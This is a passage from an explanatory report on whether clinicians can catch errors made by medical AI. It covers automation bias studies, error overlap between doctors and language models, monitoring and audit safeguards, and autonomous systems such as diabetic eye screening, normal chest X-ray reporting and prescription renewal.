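The inexperienced radiologists changed right suggestions to wrong answers as often as they corrected wrong ones, so their judgement did not help them find the errors. Only the very experienced group did better than the suggestions alone. The difference was about one percentage point, which could easily be chance with five people.

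The last column may make the radiologists look worse than they were. Some of the "errors" may have been disagreements between neighbouring BI-RADS categories rather than missed cancers. The main comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same images with no suggestion.

Experience protected radiologists more fully in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, and on some scans the software marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the software, but only 23% when they saw its false marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases.

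In those two studies, the software displayed something wrong, but in another experiment described by Sánchez, the software failed to mark cancers. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing was wrong. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors. But because the same people read the cases both ways, it shows that the software made them worse at finding cancers it had missed.

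### Explanations as an aid to checking

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether an explanation would help clinicians spot a bad model. Their 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American hospitals. They read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

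Each participant judged two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the participants also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

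| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The heat maps appeared to reduce the loss from the biased model by about two percentage points, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The heat maps should have been a strong clue. For the model biased by age, they highlighted signs of low bone density instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand what a heat map represents and what this one shows. Someone who has never used heat maps may not realise that a bright patch over the spine suggests the model is relying on the wrong part of the image.

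Explanations in words may not work much better, though they should be easier to follow. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tried to diagnose patients with rare blood diseases, then saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than the first, and sometimes worse. Showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce the effect of the biased answer. The estimates are too imprecise to show how large that effect was.

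The physicians also gave the biased answers lower ratings. Some may therefore have sensed that something was wrong without being able to find the right diagnosis, which is difficult when the disease is rare and there are many possible answers.

### Flawed advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, using their usual resources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations. The other received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

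Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, roughly 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger still.

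The trial shows that trained physicians can be misled, but the training may still have helped. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

In a larger experiment, researchers deliberately steered the advice towards harm. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, reports that 225 physicians read cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. They made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. Since the physicians avoided harm in about half of the targeted decisions, more of them may have rejected a recommendation without suspecting tampering.

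Language models also make errors that researchers did not introduce. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department, where a model drafted discharge documents for 58 patients and doctors edited them before signing. The doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%).

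The difference makes sense because a doctor who has just treated a child will probably notice a symptom the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it starts from something in the notes and may produce an ordinary medical phrase. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a general lack of editing does not explain why these errors survived. Reviewers considered none of the discrepancies in the trial's final records seriously consequential.

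Results from a ten-week pilot at Stanford look more reassuring. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that physicians assessed 100 summaries drafted by an AI system and found omissions in 25% and inaccuracies in 20%. They thought 88% of the summaries had no potential for harm, and the researchers concluded that physicians could identify the omissions when they reviewed the drafts. But these figures come from the physicians' own feedback, so any omission they overlooked is missing from the count. The physicians caught many errors, but the pilot did not measure what share they caught.

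### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

A reviewer can also notice an error and still let it through. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes what happened to a healthy man in his mid-20s after he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis.

Around that time, a summary written by Anima Health's AI tool, Annie, appeared in his record at his general practice. The practice used Annie to suggest codes and summaries for incoming documents. The summary described chest pain and breathlessness, probably from heart disease, and type 2 diabetes. It listed drugs and doses for him but didn't mention tonsillitis. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

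A person had to review every such summary before the practice filed it. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that the reviewer had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but got distracted and accidentally saved the original version.

The man later received an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes, presumably because of the false record. He decided it was an administrative error. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse asked about the diagnosis, and he said he wasn't diabetic. They looked through his notes together and found the AI summaries.

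Noble called the episode a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both could be right. The reviewer did make a mistake, but every bad summary gives a reviewer another chance to make one. A catch rate therefore has to count only the errors that are corrected in the record, since noticing an error is not enough.

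The nurse had an advantage over the reviewer because the patient was in the room to answer a question. This second catch was partly luck, since the man had already booked the blood test for another reason. A patient with several illnesses might also have been less sure that the diagnosis was wrong.

Nobody has publicly explained how the false summary arose. The invented address resembles the filler text that developers use in templates, so a glitch may have put test data into a real record. Alternatively, the model may have made everything up. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions.

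### When both miss the same cases

A second checker is most useful if it fails on different cases from the first. In a 1986 software experiment, separate programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because some inputs were harder than others.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, apply this idea to doctors and language models. There are reasons to expect the two to make different errors, because models don't get tired and doctors don't invent references the way models do. But models learn from text people wrote, so they may also pick up the habits of thought that mislead doctors. Amoei and colleagues also cite evidence from mammography that lesions radiologists find difficult are difficult for AI too.

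In the worked example of 1,000 cases, the clinician working alone gets 95 wrong and the model gets 75 wrong. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, but in the example both are wrong in 15. The table extends this to larger overlaps while keeping the accuracy of both the same.

| Cases both get wrong | Model errors the clinician could correct | Highest possible catch rate |
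|---|---|---|
| 7 (independent errors) | 68 | 91% |
| 15 (the worked example) | 60 | 80% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% |
| 75 (all of the model's errors) | 0 | 0% |

A hospital that knew only the accuracy of the model and its clinicians could not tell which row it was in.

These are also upper limits, because to reach them the clinician would have to keep the right answer every time the model disagreed. In the worked example they disagree in 140 cases, and the model is right in 80 of them. A clinician who always kept their own answer would reach the 80% catch rate but make 95 errors, 20 more than the model alone.

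Clinicians' errors can overlap more with the model's once they see its answer. In the eye-tracking study, readers working alone missed about 29% of the cancers that the AI had missed. When they worked with the AI, they missed about 61% of these cancers.

Language models can also be influenced by the clinician's errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues that examined 58 cases more closely. The model's list of possible diagnoses included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after seeing them, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. A clinician who shares their diagnoses before asking for a second opinion may therefore not get an independent one.

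*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. Adding a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis made the models, on average, 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The problem may shrink as models improve, at least when the clinician's reasoning is given only once. Some models that resisted it at first were swayed when the simulated clinician kept arguing.

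Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure the overlap before it adopts a tool. Clinicians would record their answers before seeing the model's, and the hospital would count the cases in which both were wrong. The test is sensible but needs many cases. A hospital might, for example, reject a tool if shared errors exceeded 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates above, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would clearly pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a count.

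### Skill after the software arrives

Someone who checks the software's work also needs to be able to do the task without it. In colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the screen during the procedure. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors who used it found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for those who did not.

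Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. According to Sánchez, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

If this reflects a real loss of skill, it happened quickly. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and those who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have grown used to the prompts and paid less attention without them, which might be easier to reverse than lost skill. Sánchez found no other study that measured the effect directly.

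A clinic that always uses the software might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill, because doctors appear to gain more with the software than they lose without it. The loss would matter more when the software is unavailable or misses a growth that the doctor would once have seen. A doctor who was good at catching such misses at the start may become worse at it by working with the software.

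### Conditions that help the checker

The simplest proposal is for clinicians to form their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. This is worth trying because, in the eye-tracking study, readers who worked alone found far more of the cancers that the AI had missed. But clinicians would benefit only if they stood by their judgement when the AI disagreed. The radiologists in Agarwal's study, who had the same X-ray as the software, often combined its prediction with their own view badly. Judging first also takes time, and hospitals often buy the software to save time.

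When a clinician uses a language model, each should answer before seeing the other's answer. If the model has to see the clinician's view, it helps to say how certain the clinician is. When Lopez and colleagues told three recent models that the clinician was unsure, the models recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading reasoning.

Telling people to think harder has worked less well. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which teaching medical students to stop and question their first impression did not reduce their diagnostic errors.

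Showing clinicians where to look may work better. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests that software should display a confidence level for each output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of a similar idea with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the six cases again contained planted errors. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation. The light's colour depended on the average rating that three language models from different families gave the recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

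The physicians in that trial did better partly because other models had done some of the checking. The method depends on those models not sharing ChatGPT's errors. Planted errors make this easier, because another good model can probably recognise a mistake that a researcher has inserted into a good answer. But in a case that is hard for all language models, the light might be green for a wrong recommendation.

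Clinicians also check more when checking is easy. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. A doctor can look at a marked spot on a colonoscopy screen in a second or two. Linking each sentence in a summary to its source note lets a doctor quickly check what the model wrote, though not what it left out.

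### Where clinicians and AI do better together

The largest trial of clinicians with AI, the Swedish MASAI trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the usual two radiologists without it. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. It also found a larger share of all diagnosed cancers, including those diagnosed between screening rounds (80.5% compared with 73.8%), with the same specificity. Automation bias evidently did not cancel out the benefit of AI support.

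But MASAI had no group where the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists' check improved on the AI. A trial by Goh and colleagues came closer to that comparison for difficult written cases. Fifty physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have used the model poorly or dismissed good advice, but the trial did not determine why.

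Some combinations of clinicians and algorithms do outperform either alone. Zöller and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases and got the most accurate diagnoses by combining answers from physicians and language models. Amoei and colleagues note that physicians and models differed more in their errors than the models did from one another. The physicians and models in Zöller and colleagues' study answered separately, so neither could mislead the other. The result is good evidence that human judgement adds something, but the physicians were not reviewing a machine's answers.

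A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, also cited by Amoei and colleagues, found that people and language models working together on clinical tasks did not reliably do better than whichever of the two did better alone.

### What planted errors can and cannot show

Researchers plant many errors so that they can measure how often participants catch them. Among the 40 mammograms, 30% of suggestions were wrong, and in both ChatGPT trials half of the cases contained errors. Frequent errors may make participants suspicious, so they may catch a larger share than a doctor whose software is wrong one time in a hundred. But no patient depended on their answers, so they may also have been less careful than at work. The experiments show that clinicians often accept wrong output, but the catch rates can't be applied directly to hospitals.

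The experiments also represent some failures better than others. They usually show clinicians an error on the screen, whereas the glitch that stopped the lead-test alerts in Boston left nothing on the screen to question. Glitches can also repeat the same mistake in patient after patient, and clinicians may recognise the pattern over several weeks. Jabbour's biased model repeated its mistakes too, but each clinician saw only three of its predictions. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often clinicians notice an obvious, recurring glitch.

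The neurocritical-care experiment is the closest to tampering, because someone chose the wrong advice in order to cause harm. A real attacker could do the same and also choose advice that looks reasonable. The experiment's result is more relevant to altered recommendations than to altered scans, where the evidence the doctor sees is false as well.

Studies that use written cases are least informative about whether clinicians notice missing context. The cases usually give the clinician all the relevant facts, and often give the algorithm the same ones. Participants can't examine the patient or ask a question, as the nurse in London did, so these studies probably underestimate what a clinician can catch at the bedside. But the cases also supply facts that doctors in ordinary appointments often fail to find out.

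## Other safeguards, and algorithms used without a clinician's check

Clinicians could be the best safeguard available even if they miss many of an algorithm's errors. The law professor Nicholson Price doubts that they are, because clinicians often check algorithms badly and many of the places where an algorithm would help most have no suitable clinician to check it.

### Ineffective, and often absent

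In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) describes layers of governance. Regulators and accreditation bodies can review a product nationally, and a hospital can test it on its own patients. Much of the remaining work falls to the doctor or nurse using it. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price attributes their poor record as checkers to lack of time, automation bias and gaps in training, since many doctors qualified before anyone taught them to look for algorithmic errors.

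Training might make clinicians better at checking an algorithm's answers, but it would not provide an eye specialist to a clinic that has none. Price gives the example of a tool that does part of an ophthalmologist's job. If an ophthalmologist has to confirm every answer, the tool is of no use to patients who can't reach one.

This objection applies mainly to specialists. A nurse in a remote clinic may not be able to confirm what software finds in a retinal photograph, but can still report that the patient's sight suddenly got worse last week. The objection is therefore stronger against error correction than against situational correction, which depends on knowing the patient.

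According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear, limited tasks while they remain in the loop. In the longer term, developers would test software as an independent tool in settings with little medical expertise, and experts would then audit random samples of its work.

### Who answers for the error

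In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object that having clinicians check an algorithm's output moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to reassure the patient and record the reasons, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the software was right.

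Accepting the flag is easier than overriding it, because overriding it carries a personal risk for the doctor. A doctor who is fairly sure that the flag is wrong, and who has the knowledge and authority to correct it, may therefore still let the error through.

Somebody has to answer to the patient, and a doctor can do so in a way that software can't, but the accountable person need not review every output. The hospital committee that chose an alert threshold can answer for it, and a manufacturer can answer for a defect. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a non-binding framework for AI that performs clinical functions. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) reports that the framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. *AI vendors, health systems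 join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA brief that likewise gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities.

Another reply is that the public seems to judge a hospital less harshly when a doctor took part in the decision. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, tested this in two experiments with imagined cases of patients injured by medical care. In one, about 300 people, mostly British, rated the hospital's responsibility at an average of 5.80 when AI had acted alone, 5.10 when a doctor and AI had worked together, and 4.67 when a doctor had acted alone. Their stated likelihood of taking legal action followed the same order, at 5.46, 4.82 and 4.23.

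The other experiment, with about 600 people, compared three ways for doctor and AI to work together.

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| "Autonomous" collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| "Sequential" collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| "Interactive" collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
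| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Only interactive collaboration clearly reduced blame and complaints compared with AI alone. The likelihood of legal action was also lower, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). In sequential collaboration, the doctor and the AI work one after the other, much as when a doctor signs off a finished output. Its ratings did not differ reliably from those for AI alone, so a hospital that adds a quick sign-off to protect its reputation may gain very little.

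These ratings also concern only the hospital. If participants blamed the hospital less because they blamed the doctor more, the result would be an example of what Toro-Tobon and colleagues complain about. The experiments measured reactions to an injury, so they can't show whether the doctor's involvement would have made the injury less likely.

### Watching the totals

In statistical monitoring, a hospital tracks a count from the software's outputs, such as alerts per day, and compares it with the count from a period when the software worked. This is a form of what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs and changes the system.

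Suppose a sepsis alert normally appears 135 times a day. If the alerts are independent, the daily count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √135, or about 12. A common rule is to investigate any count more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means below about 100 or above 170. A fault that removes 15% of the alerts would usually leave the daily count within these limits, but the weekly total would probably reveal it, because chance variation is proportionally smaller in larger counts.

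Real alerts are not independent, since one very ill patient can set off several, so the limits have to be wider. Slow faults are even harder to detect. If a hospital keeps recalculating its normal alert rate from recent weeks, a gradual decline like that of the amiodarone reminder becomes part of the baseline. A fixed baseline avoids this, provided the hospital counts alerts per eligible patient so that a change in patient numbers doesn't look like a fault.

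Monitoring accuracy takes longer because someone has to establish which patients had the disease. *Validation is not enough* puts this delay at days to weeks for sepsis. It also lists signals that are available sooner, including missing data, late data, alert rates and staff response times. These signals show that something has changed, but not whether patients are worse off.

The random audits that Price suggests measure accuracy more directly. Suppose experts re-examine 100 randomly chosen outputs a week and recognise every error. If the normal error rate is 1%, they will find an average of one error a week. If they investigated whenever they found four or more, they would have a false alarm about once a year. If the error rate rose to 5%, the audit would have about a 73% chance of detecting the rise in the first week. The experts would need time to read each case properly, but reviewing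 100 cases a week is far less work than checking all of them. The audit would probably miss a fault that harms one patient in 10,000.

### Checking inputs and referring doubtful cases

An input check examines the data before the algorithm uses them. It can verify that a blood result is present, recent and physically possible, that the software recognises a drug code, and that an image comes from a type of machine the model has been tested on. If the data fail the check, the software can withhold its output and show the reason. A hospital can also run invented patient records with known correct answers through the live system every night.

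Automated checks are inexpensive and unaffected by fatigue, but they can detect only problems that someone has anticipated. For example, a simple rule will reject an impossible potassium level of 400 but accept another patient's normal result that is in the record by mistake.

With referral, the software handles cases in which its confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The illustrative clinician described earlier corrects 40% of wrong outputs and spoils 2% of right ones. If that clinician checks all 1,000 cases from an algorithm that makes 50 errors, about 49 errors remain. If the clinician checks only the 200 cases the software is least certain about, and these contain 35 of the 50 errors, the clinician corrects 14 and adds about three, so about 39 errors remain in the full 1,000 cases.

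This works only if the software tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. If the 200 referred cases contained only 10 errors, as a random sample of that size would, nearly 50 errors would remain, about as many as with no review. The model that labelled a dragonfly a manhole cover with 99% probability would not have referred the picture. Software that lacks an important fact about a patient may also report high confidence, because its confidence score cannot reflect the importance of the missing fact. The referred cases may be difficult for the clinician too, which would lower the catch rate.

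### Preparing for attacks and outages

Downtime procedures, such as drills, paper forms and a recent copy of essential records, prepare staff to take over when the software stops. They help after an attack or a faulty update, but they don't address errors in software that is still running.

Security controls are meant to keep attackers out and limit what they can change. Hospitals can separate scanners from office computers, restrict who may alter a model, and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. A digital signature can protect an image after it leaves the scanner. The scanner computes a short code from the image and a secret key, and the receiving computer checks that the code still matches the image. The check fails if even one pixel has been altered, which makes it more reliable than any test a radiologist has for spotting a fake. But the signature proves only that the image hasn't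 changed since the scanner signed it, so it offers no protection if the attacker controls the scanner or has stolen the key.

Controls can cause failures of their own, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Hospitals need downtime plans even if their security is good.

### Learning from single cases

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality meetings, where colleagues reconstruct a bad outcome and look for ways to prevent the next one. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for AI. Someone reports an error or near miss, a clinician records the basic facts, and investigators preserve the input, the output, the software version and the logs. A group that includes clinicians and technical staff then reviews the case and assigns a named person to fix the cause by a set date.

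The reviewers classify each event by its trigger, the mechanism that produced the risk, the effect on care and the corrective action. In one illustrative case, a patient needs a new supply of methotrexate, a drug that people with arthritis usually take once a week and that can be fatal if they take it every day. The medication history is incomplete, a pill bottle from elsewhere suggests daily use, and the AI accepts that schedule.

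A clinician who caught this error would protect one patient. Case review is attractive mainly because it could protect later patients as well. Here it would lead to a fixed rule that checks how often the patient takes methotrexate, a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills, and a search for similar events. Reviewers also wouldn't have to choose between blaming the doctor and blaming the software, since the bottle, the missing history and the model's reliance on the bottle all contributed.

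There is little evidence for the method so far. Two reviewers classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but both appear to be among the paper's authors. Nobody has shown that the meetings reduce harm. The meetings also depend on someone noticing a failure, and Mui and colleagues accept that missing logs or an unknown software version can leave the reconstruction incomplete.

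The table matches each safeguard with the failures it can catch or contain.

| Safeguard | Glitches | Malware and tampering | Context blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's check of each output | Errors visible on the screen, but rarely missing alerts | Results that plainly don't fit the patient | Facts the clinician knows or asks about |
| Statistical monitoring and audits | Faults that change totals or error rates | Changes to many outputs, but not to one scan | Patterns shared by many patients |
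| Input checks | Missing, old or impossible data | Crude changes | Missing facts that someone has made compulsory |
| Referral of uncertain cases | Faults that make the software less certain | Changes that make the software less certain | Cases where the software can tell that a fact is missing |
| Downtime procedures | Loss of service | Loss of service | Nothing |
| Security controls | Very little | Intrusions and altered files | Nothing |
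| Case review | Causes of faults already noticed | Effects on care of incidents already noticed | Facts that the software has missed before |

Monitoring and input checks have a clear advantage over a clinician for most silent glitches, because a clinician sees one patient at a time. Digital signatures have a similar advantage for altered images. When the problem is an unrecorded fact about a single patient, no other safeguard in the table is as good as a person who asks about it. It would therefore be safer to compare the safeguards for each type of failure than to choose between clinicians and monitoring overall.

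### What hospitals do after launch

These safeguards protect patients only if hospitals use them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, most without continuous checks for declining performance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review from the same period, found 39 relevant sources. Only one was a guideline, and it included little advice on which statistics to use.

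*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil does not name the review, which makes the claim hard to check. The result also does not support Yesil's conclusion that monitoring was "entirely absent", because researchers often write about a project soon after launch and may leave out routine supervision. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with up to about 22% of all such studies reporting a mechanism.

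The result is still a reason to ask hospitals what happens after launch. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, adds that a hospital that notices a problem has no obvious way to tell other hospitals about it. FDA's reporting system is built around injuries with a clear link to a device, so a model that has become slightly worse for one group of patients may never prompt a report. Some health systems have begun to fill the gap by including ways to flag AI problems in their patient-safety reporting, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

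Price's own position also has a difficulty, because clinics that lack specialists usually lack data engineers too. Staff who can't check each output probably can't monitor the overall results either. Price answers that regulators, large medical centres and other organisations should develop shared standards and test the software centrally. That would help, but the Aberdeen mammography study suggests that central testing has limits, because the right threshold there depended on the software version of the local X-ray machines. A manufacturer or regional service would probably have to monitor the software for small clinics.

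### Algorithms that act alone

A few systems already work without a clinician's review of each case. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels of autonomy, from providing information (A0) to managing care adaptively (A4). The important boundary for human checking is between A2, where a person authorises each action, and A3, where the software may act within set limits without that approval. Liu and Liu would record those limits for each task, with the evidence for allowing them, and suspend the software's authority when the supporting conditions no longer hold. They treat greater autonomy as optional and stress that a system's level doesn't show that it is safe.

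#### Diabetic eye screening

The oldest of these systems, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in 2018 for use in ordinary clinics. A trained staff member photographs both eyes. The software rejects poor images. If the images are good enough, it either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. It is not meant for people who already have symptoms such as blurred vision, or who have had certain eye treatments.

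In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. It had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and gave a result for 96.1% of the people whose reference photographs were adequate. At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the software refers 87 of them and misses 13, and also refers about 84 patients without it. The specialist will correct the unnecessary referrals, but no specialist sees the 13 missed patients unless they develop symptoms or a later screening finds the disease.

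Missing 13 of every 100 cases is easier to accept when the patients would otherwise go unexamined. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination at their clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the others. Only 64% of the patients the AI referred then saw a specialist. If the AI is as sensitive in young people as in adults, about 56 of every 100 affected patients would reach a specialist by the AI route, compared with 22 by the usual route. This strongly supports Price's point about access.

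Other programs may do worse. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Aaron Lee and colleagues (2021) tested seven eye-screening algorithms on photographs from nearly 24,000 American veterans and found sensitivities ranging from 51% to 86%. A clinic without a specialist would have had no easy way to tell whether the algorithm it had bought was one of the less sensitive ones.

#### Normal chest X-rays

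In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which writes a final report when it is highly confident that a chest X-ray is normal. It leaves all other images to a radiologist, so it is an example of referral by uncertainty.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested the program on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Experienced chest radiologists considered 1,100 of the images abnormal. The software marked 1,090 of these (99%) as unsuitable for an automatic report, and missed one of the 617 images with critical findings. The original hospital reports had identified 72% of the abnormal images.

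The software achieved this by clearing few images. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, about 8% of all the X-rays in the study, so radiologists would still have read more than nine in ten. It also cleared the 10 abnormal images it missed, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong, though mostly about less urgent findings. A later Danish study of another program found that its mistakes tended to be more serious than those of radiologists, so the findings a program misses may be more serious even when its miss rate is low.

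No radiologist checks an image that the software has cleared, but the doctor who ordered it still sees the patient and can question the report.

#### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI asks patients about their health and can renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The pilot excludes some drugs, such as those for pain and attention deficit disorder, and sends uncertain cases to a doctor. Politico reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI acted alone.

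If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. A dangerous combination that occurs once in several thousand patients would probably not appear among them. Doctronic also reported that its treatment plans agreed with those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but this doesn't measure the error rate for renewals, because deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe.

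Renewals look routine but often depend on a fact that has changed or was never recorded. Besides the methotrexate case, Mui and colleagues describe an AI that recommends renewing an oestrogen-containing contraceptive for a patient who has had a blood clot in a deep vein. Fixed rules could catch both errors if the software had the right information. If the clot wasn't in the record, the patient would have to mention it, and a program that asks every patient about clots might be better at finding out than a hurried doctor. A pharmacist can also intervene before the patient takes the drug.

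### What these tasks share

All three systems can take only a few actions, and their developers can specify in advance which patients or medicines to exclude. Each system also passes the cases it does not clear to a person. An eye specialist examines the patients referred by the screening program, a radiologist reads the X-rays that are not clearly normal, and a doctor handles the doubtful renewals. False all-clears are the only errors that no one reviews, so developers can concentrate on making them rare.

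There is also usually time to correct a mistake later. Retinopathy tends to develop slowly, and a patient wrongly given the all-clear may return for another test a year later. But if a hospital let software decide alone which patients didn't need to be examined for sepsis, some of them could die within hours, before the mistake was corrected.

None of this protects the systems from glitches or dataset shift. If a new X-ray machine made diseased lungs look normal to ChestLink, no radiologist would read the affected images. Monitoring could still reveal the problem if the share of X-rays the program cleared rose from its usual 8% or 9% to 15%, and the hospital could then send every image to a radiologist until engineers found the cause.

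The tasks differ most in how vulnerable they are to context blindness. A photograph contains most of what a program needs to recognise retinopathy, and the patient's money troubles or other illnesses rarely change how the retina looks. But whether a prescription is safe to renew may depend on a recent pregnancy, a drug from another clinic or how the patient takes the tablets at home. The case for acting without a clinician is therefore strongest for the eye test and weakest for the prescription, even though renewing a prescription seems simpler.
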